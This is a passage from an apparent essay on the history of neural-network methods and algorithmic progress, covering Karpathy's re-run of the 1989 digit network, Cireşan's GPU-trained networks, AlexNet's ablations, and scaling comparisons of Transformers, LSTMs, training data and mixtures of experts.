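The rule makes rewarded actions more likely. It needs no model of the task, but it learns only from attempts that earn some reward. If one attempt in a million succeeds, a million attempts provide about one to learn from. Related rules are practical for today's language models because these models start with a reasonable chance of solving a problem.

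Pruning removes weights that contribute little. Optimal Brain Damage, the Bell Labs method that shrank one of the zip-code networks, estimates how much the error will rise when a weight w is removed as ½·h·w², where h measures how sharply the error curves as that weight changes. Pruning was later revived, with mixed results in practice. Fedus and colleagues note that current hardware often can't take advantage of removed weights that are scattered through a table, but can easily skip a whole expert.

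In model compression, a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger model or a group of models. Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published the method under that name in 2006, and Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularized a version called distillation in 2015. Schmidhuber traces the idea to his 1991 sequence chunker, in which one network learned to imitate another. The chunker does resemble these later methods, but the 2015 work built on the 2006 paper.

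Schmidhuber's fast weights of 1991 are a table that one network rewrites while it reads a sequence, like the table memory in xLSTM. A later version first looks up what the table C already holds under a key k and then writes only the difference from the new value v:

C_t = C_{t−1} + β · (v_t − C_{t−1}k_t) · k_tᵀ

The number β sets how much of the old entry to replace. Raschka reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses a gated form of this rule in three of every four blocks and ordinary attention in the fourth, because the table retrieves details less precisely. This version of linear attention descends directly from fast weights, since Schmidhuber's own group proposed it for Transformers in 2021. Whether linear attention in general does is disputed. Its formulas match those of fast weights, but the researchers who introduced it in 2020 started from the Transformer and wanted an approximation that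 needed less computation. It is even more doubtful that the Transformer itself descends from fast weights.

### The ideas that disappeared

The table includes only ideas that eventually worked, so it cannot give a success rate. It would look the same whether the six successes came from 60 comparable ideas (10%) or from 6,000 (0.1%).

Reading lists have the same problem. The research group Bau Lab publishes a list of what it calls the greatest hits of deep learning, with ten entries for 1990 to 2010. The NIPS conference accepted 198 papers in 2003 alone. Many of those had nothing to do with neural networks, but ten papers in 21 years is clearly a tiny selection.

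Some work from this period was later discarded. Cascade-correlation, which builds a network by adding one hidden unit at a time, had many users in the early 1990s and few later. Layer-wise pretraining with restricted Boltzmann machines was popular for about five years. Researchers also put much effort into optimizers that use the curvature of the error, but most later networks were trained with variants of plain gradient descent. Shazeer and colleagues list mixtures of experts whose experts were support vector machines or Gaussian processes, and others with an infinite number of experts. None of these variants became a standard part of large models.

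The average delay among known successes is also too short as an estimate for all ideas that will eventually succeed. An idea from 2006 that takes 34 years to come into wide use, as fast weights did, will not do so until 2040, so no table compiled today could include it. For the same reason, any judgment that an idea has been dropped is provisional. In 2005 a historian could reasonably have listed mixtures of experts as a dead end for large-scale use.

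A fair count of how many ideas later came into wide use would start with a sample chosen without knowledge of the outcome, such as every new training method or network design at NIPS between 1990 and 1995. It would need a definition of wide use and the same waiting period for every idea, perhaps 30 years. Someone, preferably not a person claiming credit, would have to decide whether each later success used the old idea or reinvented it. The count should also separate ideas that failed in a large test from ideas that nobody tested at scale, since only the first group is known to have failed. It would still miss methods that researchers tried on their workstations and never published. Drawing any conclusion about scarce computing power in particular would require the same count for a period when computing power was plentiful.

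## Two tests that separate the algorithm from the machine

Methods and computers improved together between 1990 and 2010, but two later experiments come close to separating their effects. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, added later methods to the 1989 digit-recognition network while keeping its size and the amount of data the same. In 2010 a group in Lugano had trained old-fashioned networks on a much faster chip.

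### Later methods on the network of 1989

Karpathy rebuilt the Bell Labs zip-code network with modern software, and the machine learning conference ICLR published his account as an invited blog post. The original digits appear to be lost, so he shrank MNIST images to 16 by 16 pixels and drew 7,291 at random for training and 2,007 for testing. He also had to guess some details missing from the 1989 paper, such as which maps in the first layer feed which maps in the second. After 23 passes through the training data, the same number as in the original, his network misclassified 4.09% of the test digits, compared with 5.0% in 1989.

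He then added one change after another and kept each of them. The last column of the table scales the original three days by the number of images the network processed.

| Version | Passes | Test error | Time on the 1989 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 4.09% | 3 days |
| With cross-entropy loss | 23 | 4.38% | 3 days |
| With the AdamW optimizer | 23 | 3.59% | 3 days |
| With shifted images | 60 | 2.19% | 8 days |
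| With dropout and rectified units | 80 | 1.59% | 10 days |

The 1989 network had ten tanh outputs, and training reduced the squared difference between each output and a target of 1 or −1. A tanh unit that is confidently wrong learns slowly, because it sits on the flat end of its curve. If its output is −0.99 and the target is 1, the correction is proportional to 1.99 × 0.02, or about 0.04. Karpathy removed the final tanh, turned the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and used the cross-entropy

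E = −log p

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct digit. The correction to that digit's score is proportional to 1 − p. With p = 0.01 it is 0.99, about 25 times as strong. The network now fitted every training digit perfectly but did slightly worse on new ones.

AdamW, an optimizer from 2017, gives each weight its own step size:

w ← w − η · ( m / √v + λ · w )

Here m is a running average of the weight's recent slopes, and v is a running average of their squares. A steady slope of 0.001 and a steady slope of 10 both give m/√v = 1, so they produce the same step. The term λ·w pulls every weight towards zero, which discourages the network from memorizing its examples. Karpathy added both parts at once, so his result doesn't show which of them helped.

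The largest improvement came from shifting each image by up to one pixel horizontally and vertically, which gives nine versions of every digit. This required more training passes, but Karpathy checked that extra passes without the shifts made little difference. Dropout then zeroed a random quarter of the inputs to the layer of 30 hidden units, a different quarter for every image, so that no unit could depend on any other particular unit. He replaced the tanh curves with rectified units at the same time, but found that this hardly helped by itself.

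Together the changes removed about 60% of the errors without making the finished network slower. Karpathy estimated that they required almost four times as much training, or nearly 12 days on the 1989 machine. The table lists ten days because it counts only the number of passes through the training data, which rose by a factor of 3.5.

The original methods also improved with more data, reaching 2.74% error after 100 passes over 50,000 training digits, about seven times the original number. The finished network would again have been no slower, but training it on the 1989 machine would have taken about three months. The later methods reached a lower error with a seventh of the labelled digits and less than an eighth of the arithmetic. With the larger dataset, they reached 1.25%.

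Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. Normalizing the weights achieved little. A miniature vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and compares them with each other, did worse than the convolutional network at about the same number of weights and operations. The Transformer has fewer assumptions about images built in, and 7,291 digits are probably too few to make up for that. Other well-known inventions, such as skip connections and batch normalization, mostly solve problems that appear in much larger networks. He concluded that if he had travelled back to 1989 with what he knew, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

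### How far to trust the re-run

With 2,007 test digits and an error rate of about 4%, chance can move a result by roughly nine digits, or 0.4 percentage points. The effects of cross-entropy and AdamW are about that small, and Karpathy reports a single run for each change. Chance is unlikely to explain the roughly 28 errors removed by shifting the images, or the total reduction of about 50. He also watched the test error while making changes and mentions no separate set of digits for choosing between methods. Any change that happened to suit the test digits would therefore look better than it is.

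Substituting MNIST for the original mail may matter more. The Bell Labs group had traced about three-quarters of the errors of its second zip-code network to badly separated digits or wrong labels. No training method could have removed those errors, so a 60% reduction may have been impossible on the original mail. MNIST digits are cleaner and left more room for improvement.

Hindsight also made the search much faster. Karpathy picked from methods that three decades of research had shown to work, and a basic run took 90 seconds on his laptop. Someone working in 1989 would have had to find the same methods among many that fail, using one workstation that could complete between 35 and 120 such runs a year. The re-run is therefore good evidence that 1989 hardware could have supported a much better digit reader, but poor evidence of how long people with that hardware would have needed to invent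 one.

### Training on graphics processors before 2010

A graphics processor (GPU) is a chip designed to draw the images in video games. It contains hundreds of small processors that do the same calculation on different parts of a picture at once. The units in a layer of a neural network also do the same calculation in parallel, so the chip suits neural networks well.

The first attempts to run neural networks on graphics processors came during the winter. Schmidhuber (2021) lists a 20-fold speed-up of a plain network from 2004 and a fourfold speed-up of a shallow convolutional network from 2006. Patrice Simard, who had worked on elastic distortions at Microsoft, co-authored the 2006 work. Until 2007, programmers had to express calculations as drawing operations, which made the code hard to write and debug. Nvidia then offered CUDA, a programming language similar to C.

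According to Understanding AI, downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. Hinton's group used CUDA for speech recognition in 2009. Hinton told a conference audience to buy Nvidia cards, but Nvidia declined when he then asked for a free one.

### Plain networks, given forty times the speed

Researchers knew that error signals fade in deep networks, and most concluded that plain deep networks were not worth training. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether these networks might just need more training time. They trained fully connected networks by ordinary backpropagation, one image at a time, without convolution, momentum or layer-wise pretraining. They used the scaled tanh activation function recommended in 1998.

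Their computer had a GTX 280 graphics card, which ran the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as its ordinary processor. If hardware speed doubled every 20 months, general progress would have taken about nine years to produce the same gain.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Training time | Test error on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 500 units | 1.34 million | 23 hours | 0.49% |
| 1,500 down to 500, three layers | 3.26 million | 44 hours | 0.46% |
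| 2,000 down to 500, four layers | 6.69 million | 67 hours | 0.41% |
| 2,500 down to 500, five layers | 12.11 million | 115 hours | 0.35% |
| Nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 million | 108 hours | 0.44% |

The best network would have needed about six months to train on the ordinary processor. Cireşan and colleagues estimate more than 10¹⁵ weight updates per network, or roughly 10¹⁶ operations at six per update. At the speed of LeNet-5's training in 1998, those operations would have taken about three decades.

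The previous records were 0.39% for a convolutional network with pretraining and 0.40% for one without. A lead of four or five test digits could be chance, but it was remarkable that a plain network had matched them at all. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, later reached 0.31% by combining several such networks.

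The experiment was a less clean comparison than its abstract suggests, because it relied on distorted training images as well as the "good old" backpropagation credited there. A network with 12 million weights would normally memorize 60,000 digits. To prevent this, the program distorted the whole training set afresh before every pass, using the elastic distortions of 2003 along with rotation, slanting and scaling. Elastic distortions had already cut a plain network's error from 1.1% to 0.7%, so a change of method had removed about 40 errors before the graphics card and the larger networks removed another 35.

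The starting weights were also better than they look. The program drew them uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05, which gives a variance of 0.00083. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, n·v is 0.83. The scaled tanh has a slope of 1.14 at zero, and multiplying n·v by the square of that slope gives a factor of about 1.09 per layer. After nine layers, the average square of the signal has roughly doubled, which is harmless. With 100 units per layer, the same interval would have shrunk it about nine-fold at every layer. The networks in Lugano therefore didn't have the fading signals that had caused others to fail, so their success doesn't show that longer training would have overcome a bad start.

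The graphics card was needed to set the record, but not to discover that deep plain networks can learn. Cireşan and colleagues report that networks of up to 12 million weights got below 1% error in less than two hours on the card. The same training would take at most 80 hours on an ordinary processor, so someone with a good desktop computer could have run it in 2008. On a machine of the late 1990s, which they put at 20 times slower, it would have taken up to about two months.

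### AlexNet taken apart

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition with both new methods and new hardware, on a dataset that was only three years old. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) measured many of AlexNet's components separately, so we can roughly divide the credit.

Most of the design was old. AlexNet had five convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained by backpropagation with momentum. Understanding AI finds few architectural differences from LeCun's networks of the 1990s apart from size: 60 million weights against LeNet-5's 60,000. Random crops and mirror images of the photographs extended an old technique for enlarging a training set. The newer parts, and the second graphics processor, had these effects on the top-1 error, the share of photographs for which the network's first choice is wrong:

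| Component | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rectified units instead of tanh | six times faster to a fixed training error, in a smaller test |
| Dropout | no figure; heavy overfitting without it, but twice as many training steps |
| Normalizing each unit against neighbouring maps | 1.4 points |
| Overlapping subsampling windows | 0.4 points |
| Random changes of colour and brightness | over 1 point |
| Averaging the predictions for ten crops of a photograph | 1.5 points |
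| Two graphics processors and a larger network | 1.7 points |

On the 2010 test photographs, AlexNet's top-1 error was 37.5%, compared with 45.7% for the best published method with hand-designed features. The gains reported in percentage points for four of AlexNet's methods add up to a little over 4, about half of the 8.2-point gap. Separate gains don't strictly add up, but a network without any of the four methods would probably still have won. We can't tell whether it would have won without rectified units or dropout, because Krizhevsky and colleagues give no ImageNet error without them.

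Rectified units are the clearest case of a method that substituted for faster hardware. A four-layer network using them on CIFAR-10 reached a training error of 25% with one-sixth of the compute it needed with tanh units. If the same factor held for AlexNet, training it with tanh would have taken over a month instead of five to six days. Krizhevsky and colleagues say that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older activation functions.

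The hardware contributed much more than a factor of six. AlexNet's layer sizes imply about 720 million multiply-adds for one forward run, so 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. At LeNet-5's training speed in 1998, this would have taken more than a thousand years. Doubling that speed every 20 months for fourteen years would have cut the time to about four years, and two graphics processors cut it to less than a week. Each card had only 3 GB of memory, so Krizhevsky split the network across two.

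Faster chips would have been of little use without ImageNet's labelled photographs. Fei-Fei Li's earlier collection, Caltech 101, had about 9,000 images, and AlexNet overfit even on 1.2 million unless it was trained with dropout and image distortions. Li's group calculated that labelling ImageNet with student helpers would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, cut this to two years, and faster processors and better neural network algorithms had little to do with that reduction.

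The competition result overstates the lead of a single network because the winning entry averaged the predictions of seven, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. The entry's top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct label was missing from the top five guesses, was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2%, still eight percentage points lower than the runner-up's.

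A convolutional network from Lugano, later called DanNet after Dan Cireşan, provides a partial control. It ran on graphics processors but used neither rectified units nor dropout, and Schmidhuber reports that it won four image contests before AlexNet appeared. In a 2011 traffic-sign contest, it misread 0.56% of the signs, compared with an average of 1.16% for people. Convolution and fast hardware were therefore enough to win those contests. None of them involved recognizing a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs, where dropout may have mattered more.

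### How the participants divide the credit

In lectures after AlexNet, Hinton named four problems with neural networks in the 1980s. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, the starting weights were badly chosen, and the units had the wrong non-linearity.

Hinton had not always given this explanation. In an undated abstract, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, he blames a shortage of labelled data and the difficulty of optimization, and proposes layer-wise pretraining as a solution to both. AlexNet then succeeded without pretraining. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that many researchers had wrongly thought it too difficult to train deep networks from random weights. They say such networks had needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation".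 The epilogue goes further and calls Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

The experiments support the first two items on Hinton's list. Training the 1989 network on seven times as many digits cut its error by a third with no change of method, although Karpathy also trained it for longer. The graphics card shortened a six-month run to five days. The case for the starting weights is weaker, because AlexNet and the Lugano networks all trained successfully with one simple fixed range for every layer. Switching the non-linearity to rectified units barely helped the small 1989 network but sped up the larger one on CIFAR-10 sixfold. Unless distorted images count as data, the list also leaves out the change that produced the biggest single gain in Karpathy's re-run.

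In his *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022), which has a section titled "It's the Hardware, Stupid!", Schmidhuber describes speeding up known techniques on graphics processors as the only really important task for convolutional networks around 2011. He thinks rectified units and dropout helped but were not required. He dates rectified units to work by Fukushima in 1969 and treats dropout as a variant of a rule that Stephen Hanson published in 1990. If he is right about the dates, nearly everything in AlexNet was available, at least in a related form, when the winter began.

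The 2010 results support him on digits, if the distortions of 2003 count as a known technique. They don't support the broader conclusion of Cireşan, Schmidhuber and their co-authors that hardware progress "may be more important" than progress in algorithms. The team measured the value of faster hardware with the method held nearly fixed, but did not run the opposite comparison. Karpathy ran that comparison and removed 60% of the errors with less than four times the training compute. Schmidhuber's own LSTM is another counterexample, because faster computers alone would have done little for ordinary recurrent networks.

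Hinton and Schmidhuber both have a stake in the answer. Hinton's group worked on pretraining, rectified units and dropout, and Schmidhuber's wrote some of the fastest GPU code of the time. Peter Norvig, a longtime research director at Google, has less to gain. In an interview quoted in Liu's *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (2024), he says that computing power was probably the biggest difference, that data was really important, and that the changes in algorithms were small.

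Norvig's main illustration is a memory from his student days at Berkeley. After a talk by Hinton in about 1981, he and his fellow students built a neural network from scratch. It learned XOR and then something slightly harder. On their first real problem, it ran overnight and for another day without converging, so they went back to knowledge-based systems. He thinks it would probably have converged in five seconds with today's computing power.

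He may be right, but poor starting weights, a bad learning rate or a programming error could also have prevented convergence. Given the date, the students may also have used a weaker learning rule, since the paper that made backpropagation popular appeared only in 1986. Slow hardware certainly harmed them in one respect, because each attempt took a day or two and they gave up before they could find out what was wrong.

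## Do improvements keep their size as models grow?

Rectified units barely helped Karpathy's small 1989 network, but they made a larger network learn CIFAR-10 six times as fast. If a gain can differ that much between two small networks, measuring it on a workstation is a poor way to predict its size in a run a billion times larger. The best evidence comes from language models, because researchers have compared old and new methods using different amounts of computing power. Their results differ, but the gain from switching from the LSTM to the Transformer, the largest improvement of recent decades, seems to have grown with computing power.

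### A gain that depends on the budget

To see whether a compute-equivalent gain changes with scale, one can write it as a function of the new method's training compute C:

g(C) = C_old / C

Here C_old is the compute the old method needs to match a run of C operations with the new one. Researchers usually score language models by their loss, the cross-entropy of each prediction averaged over the text. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a perplexity of e^5.3, or about 200. Over a wide range, the loss falls roughly as a power of compute:

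loss = E + A · C^(−a)

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. If the old method has the constants A_old and a, and the new one has A_new and b, setting their losses equal gives

g(C) = (A_old / A_new)^(1/a) · C^(b/a − 1)

The gain is the same at every size if both methods have the same exponent, because C cancels out, but it keeps growing with size if the new method has a larger exponent.

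In an invented example, the old method has an exponent of 0.06. Method X has the same exponent and always needs half the compute. Method Y has an exponent of 0.08 and matches the old method at 10¹⁵ operations, so its gain at C operations is (C/10¹⁵)^(1/3).

| Training compute | Gain of X | Gain of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 2 | 0.1 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2 | 10 |
| 10²¹ | 2 | 100 |

A researcher with 10¹² operations would find Y ten times less efficient than the old method and drop it. One with 10¹⁵ would see no difference and choose X.

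### The Transformer against the LSTM

A team at Google published the Transformer in 2017. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, a query q, a key k and a value v. A language model then gives each token t a weighted average of the values of that token and all earlier ones:

output_t = Σ_s p_ts · v_s,  where p_ts = e^(q_t·k_s/√d) / Σ_r e^(q_t·k_r/√d)

Here d is the length of a key. This step, called attention, lets a token use information from any earlier token directly, while an LSTM has to carry that information forward in its cells.

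Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained Transformers and LSTMs on text from the web. The Transformers came in 12 sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and the LSTMs in 16, from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. Each network was trained on 40 tokens per weight. For each design, they searched for the best learning rate at 11 widths and fitted a rule for how it changes with size. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors.

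The LSTM had a single layer and a forget gate, and its settings came mostly from a strong recipe published in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues left out dropout after a small test in which it raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5. They also tried two layers, which did worse at every size. The fitted curves were

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

modern Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

The gain therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loose threshold (a loss of 5.3) and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one. The fitted curves give a gain of about 77 times at the compute budgets of 2017. The figure of 29 probably already depends on extending the LSTM's curve, because by these fits an LSTM would need about 10¹⁸ operations to reach the stricter threshold, and the largest one in the experiment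 used about 10¹⁷.

Other estimates of the Transformer's gain vary widely. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compared published translation systems and estimated a factor of 20 to 50. The basic Transformer of 2017 used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations and did at least as well as an older system that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated a factor of 7.2 from a statistical analysis of many models, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. If the gain grows with compute, no single number could be right for every amount of compute, though differences in the tasks and the older systems also affect the estimates.

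### Where a factor of 22,000 might come from

Ho and colleagues are better known for a much larger figure. They used 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a power law in which each passing year multiplies the effective number of weights N and the effective amount of data D by fixed factors:

N_eff = N · e^(α·(year − start))  and  D_eff = D · e^(β·(year − start))

Under this model, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with an interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Continuing that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, which Ho and colleagues called a naive extrapolation. Their data showed no gain as large as 10,000-fold, and they warned that some improvements might work only at certain scales.

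The formula gives every method of a given year the same gain at 10¹⁵ operations as at 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues found nothing like 22,000 at small budgets. They multiplied their 7.9 by estimates from the literature for mixtures of experts (2), better data (3) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6), which gave about 76. They came much closer by extending their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a 2023 budget:

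| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between weights and data | 3.7 |
| Changes whose gain stays constant | 2.6 |
| Together | about 3,360 |

Because the gains multiply, their shares are easiest to compare using logarithms. The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88% of the logarithm of the total, 3,360. That total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokens, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

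A single invention can therefore look like years of steady progress. A 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives an example in which the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 budgets and 10N times as efficient at 2025 budgets, and only the size of the runs changes in between. The method of Ho and colleagues would record another tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years.

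The choice of baseline also affects whether an improvement appears to grow. Gundlach and colleagues took a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers and assumed that the experts double efficiency at every size. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of Transformers without experts.

### Five orders of magnitude of extrapolation

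The LSTM experiments stop at about 10¹⁷ operations, but the figure of 3,360 applies to a budget 100,000 times larger, so small errors in the exponents can change it greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The upper end is above the estimate they set out to explain. The conclusion that the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress is firmer than any of the totals, because it held in every case.

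The experiment also covers only very small networks. The vocabulary had 50,257 entries, so in the largest LSTM, with 384 hidden units, the word vectors would take up about 19 million of the 20.5 million weights, leaving little more than a million for the recurrent part. The results may not hold for LSTMs with nearly all their weights in the hidden layers.

LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers spent years finding good settings for large Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues report finding very little work on scaling LSTMs. More careful tuning at every size might narrow the gap or change the exponent. The later xLSTM experiments suggest that recurrent designs had considerable room for improvement. The comparison uses a network that was available in 2012, which suits a history of progress but doesn't establish the limits of recurrent networks.

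Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published Anson Ho's discussion of an earlier version of their paper, which questions his estimate. Ho is persuaded that the size of improvements depends on scale, but he calls the extrapolation heroic. He also accepts a serious criticism of his 2024 estimate, which assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. Dropping that assumption could reduce the estimated annual growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

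### What a small trial can miss

The better balance between weights and data, worth 3.7 in the table, shows how hard a valuable change can be to notice. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much of it to spend on a larger network and how much on more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that the number of weights grow as C^0.73. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that weights and data should grow at about the same rate, and used the new rule to train a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching between the rules, which gives roughly these values:

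| Training compute | Gain from the 2022 rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.9 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |

At about 10¹⁹ operations, the two rules recommend nearly the same network, so comparing them directly at that scale would show no difference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this is partly why the correction took two years. The correction made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it took an expensive series of large runs.

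A useful change can also look harmful. Sanderson and colleagues added several components to two small Transformers and measured how many training steps each version needed to match the unmodified network. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention shares keys and values among parallel attention units, which saves memory when the model generates text. Layer normalization keeps signals at a steady size, and rotary encoding represents how far apart two tokens are.

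| Change | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and a faster attention program | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Both attention changes clearly hurt the smaller network and were close to neutral in the larger one, so Sanderson and colleagues call them compute-dependent and call the others compute-independent. The second label fits their results badly, because the combined gain fell by about half when the network roughly doubled in size. The table is also inconsistent, since both attention changes gave the larger network a lower final loss than the unmodified version, which by their definition means a gain of at least 1. Two sizes and unfinished training runs can't establish a trend, but they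 show that testing at only one size can be misleading.

Small trials can also make a change look more useful than it will be at larger scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory limited to small runs therefore risks keeping changes that soon stop helping, as well as rejecting ones that would have helped in larger runs. Bell Labs had the same problem with learning curves that crossed as the amount of data changed, rather than the size of the whole run.

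The obvious remedy is to test at several sizes. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who thinks that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments and points out that progress hasn't slowed even though few laboratories can afford the largest runs. Josephson, who worked on the study by Sanderson and colleagues, replies that even a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of expensive processors. Both have a point. Gundlach and colleagues needed only a modest budget to detect the Transformer's steeper curve, using eight processors for three days. But they knew which comparison to make, and they benefited from decades of hardware progress. At the speed of LeNet-5's training in 1998, even their smallest Transformer would have taken well over a year to train.

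### Budgets of the 1990s

That smallest run used about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations. The long-run trend in training compute rose from roughly 10¹¹ operations in 1990 to 2 × 10¹⁴ in 2010, so typical training runs throughout the period used less compute than any run in the experiment. Any claim about them requires extrapolating the fits downwards, and is less secure than the fits themselves.

The two fitted curves cross at about 10¹³ operations, though this estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten. Below the crossing, the LSTM would be more efficient. A Transformer invented in 1997 might therefore have performed worse than the LSTM in a fair test on the machines of the time, much as Karpathy's miniature vision Transformer performed worse than the convolutional network. A workstation with one processor would also have gained little from the Transformer's ability to process many tokens at once.

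Researchers could demonstrate the value of some of the period's ideas without more compute. The LSTM, for example, outperformed ordinary recurrent networks in tests small enough for a workstation. The tests could be small because a longer time lag made them harder without requiring a larger network. The effect of the compute budget on an improvement's size matters most when researchers can't isolate the obstacle that a new method removes and reproduce it in a small problem.

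### Changes that kept their size

Most of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested gave modest gains that varied little across the model sizes they tried. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights and replaced one part at a time with an older or simpler version. Better placement of the normalization step gave a 1.87-fold gain, and the AdamW optimizer gave a 1.67-fold gain over plain gradient descent with momentum. Rotary encoding gave a 1.44-fold gain and a newer activation function 1.17-fold, while learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

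They then built a "retro" Transformer with four older parts and trained it at many sizes. Its scaling exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. Plain gradient descent and AdamW scaled in nearly the same way, though training with plain gradient descent was less stable. A group with a fixed budget could find and use improvements of this kind.

The separate gains from the four modern parts multiply to 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would do worse than in the original because the other parts don't suit it. Replacing one part therefore exaggerates how much that part contributed. The 1.33 figure is uncertain because it comes from fitted lines, while individual training curves gave 2.7.

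Counting operations also leaves out that better normalization can make a large training run possible at all, as better starting weights did for the 30-layer network of 2015. This benefit doesn't show up in a small network that trains well either way.

### How much was data?

Better training data may explain more of the recent progress than better networks do. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. At the largest budget, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text was worth a factor of 12.0, while the change in model design was worth a factor of 3.7.

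The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the web and used a classifier trained to select documents that improve a model. Like the distorted digits of 2003, this work improves the examples and leaves the network unchanged.

Patel and Han started their comparison with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and chose the best balance of weights and data for every run. Their comparison therefore excludes both of the scale-dependent changes that Gundlach and colleagues consider most important. The two results are compatible, because the Transformer could account for most of the progress since 2012, and data for most of the progress within Transformers since 2019.

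Patel and Han doubt that the factor of 12 would hold for much larger models. A small network has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may benefit from more text of lower quality. Careful selection also leaves less text, and repeating it dozens of times does harm. They found that data and model design had mostly independent effects on the test scores, but the gains in compute don't multiply. Improving both together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44.

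Data also explains some recent evidence better than scale does. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms alone would not explain.

### Mixtures of experts

Gundlach and colleagues didn't train any mixtures of experts, and assumed from earlier studies that the gain is at most twofold at every size. Several other groups had already reported larger gains that grow with the budget. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues varied the size of the experts and found that the advantage over ordinary Transformers widens as the model and the training budget grow. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) draws on more than 300 trained models and reports a more than sevenfold gain for one with 17.5 billion weights.

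The gain may grow slowly with compute. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) puts it at about 3× for 10²¹ operations and a little over 3.5× for 10²⁴. It therefore grows by roughly 5% for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 140% for the Transformer's gain over the LSTM.

The evidence is mixed. According to *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026), a 2022 study found that the benefit of routing tokens to experts diminished as models grew. This may be because the study kept the dataset fixed, and additional experts need additional text to learn from. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) uses theory to describe when more experts mainly change the constant in the power law rather than the exponent. In that case the gain would level off.

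All these figures count only arithmetic operations. *Towards Greater Leverage* leaves memory and communication between processors to future work, though both can determine whether a mixture is worth using. A sevenfold gain in operations may be a much smaller gain in money or time, especially for a group without a large cluster.

### Forecasts for a fixed budget

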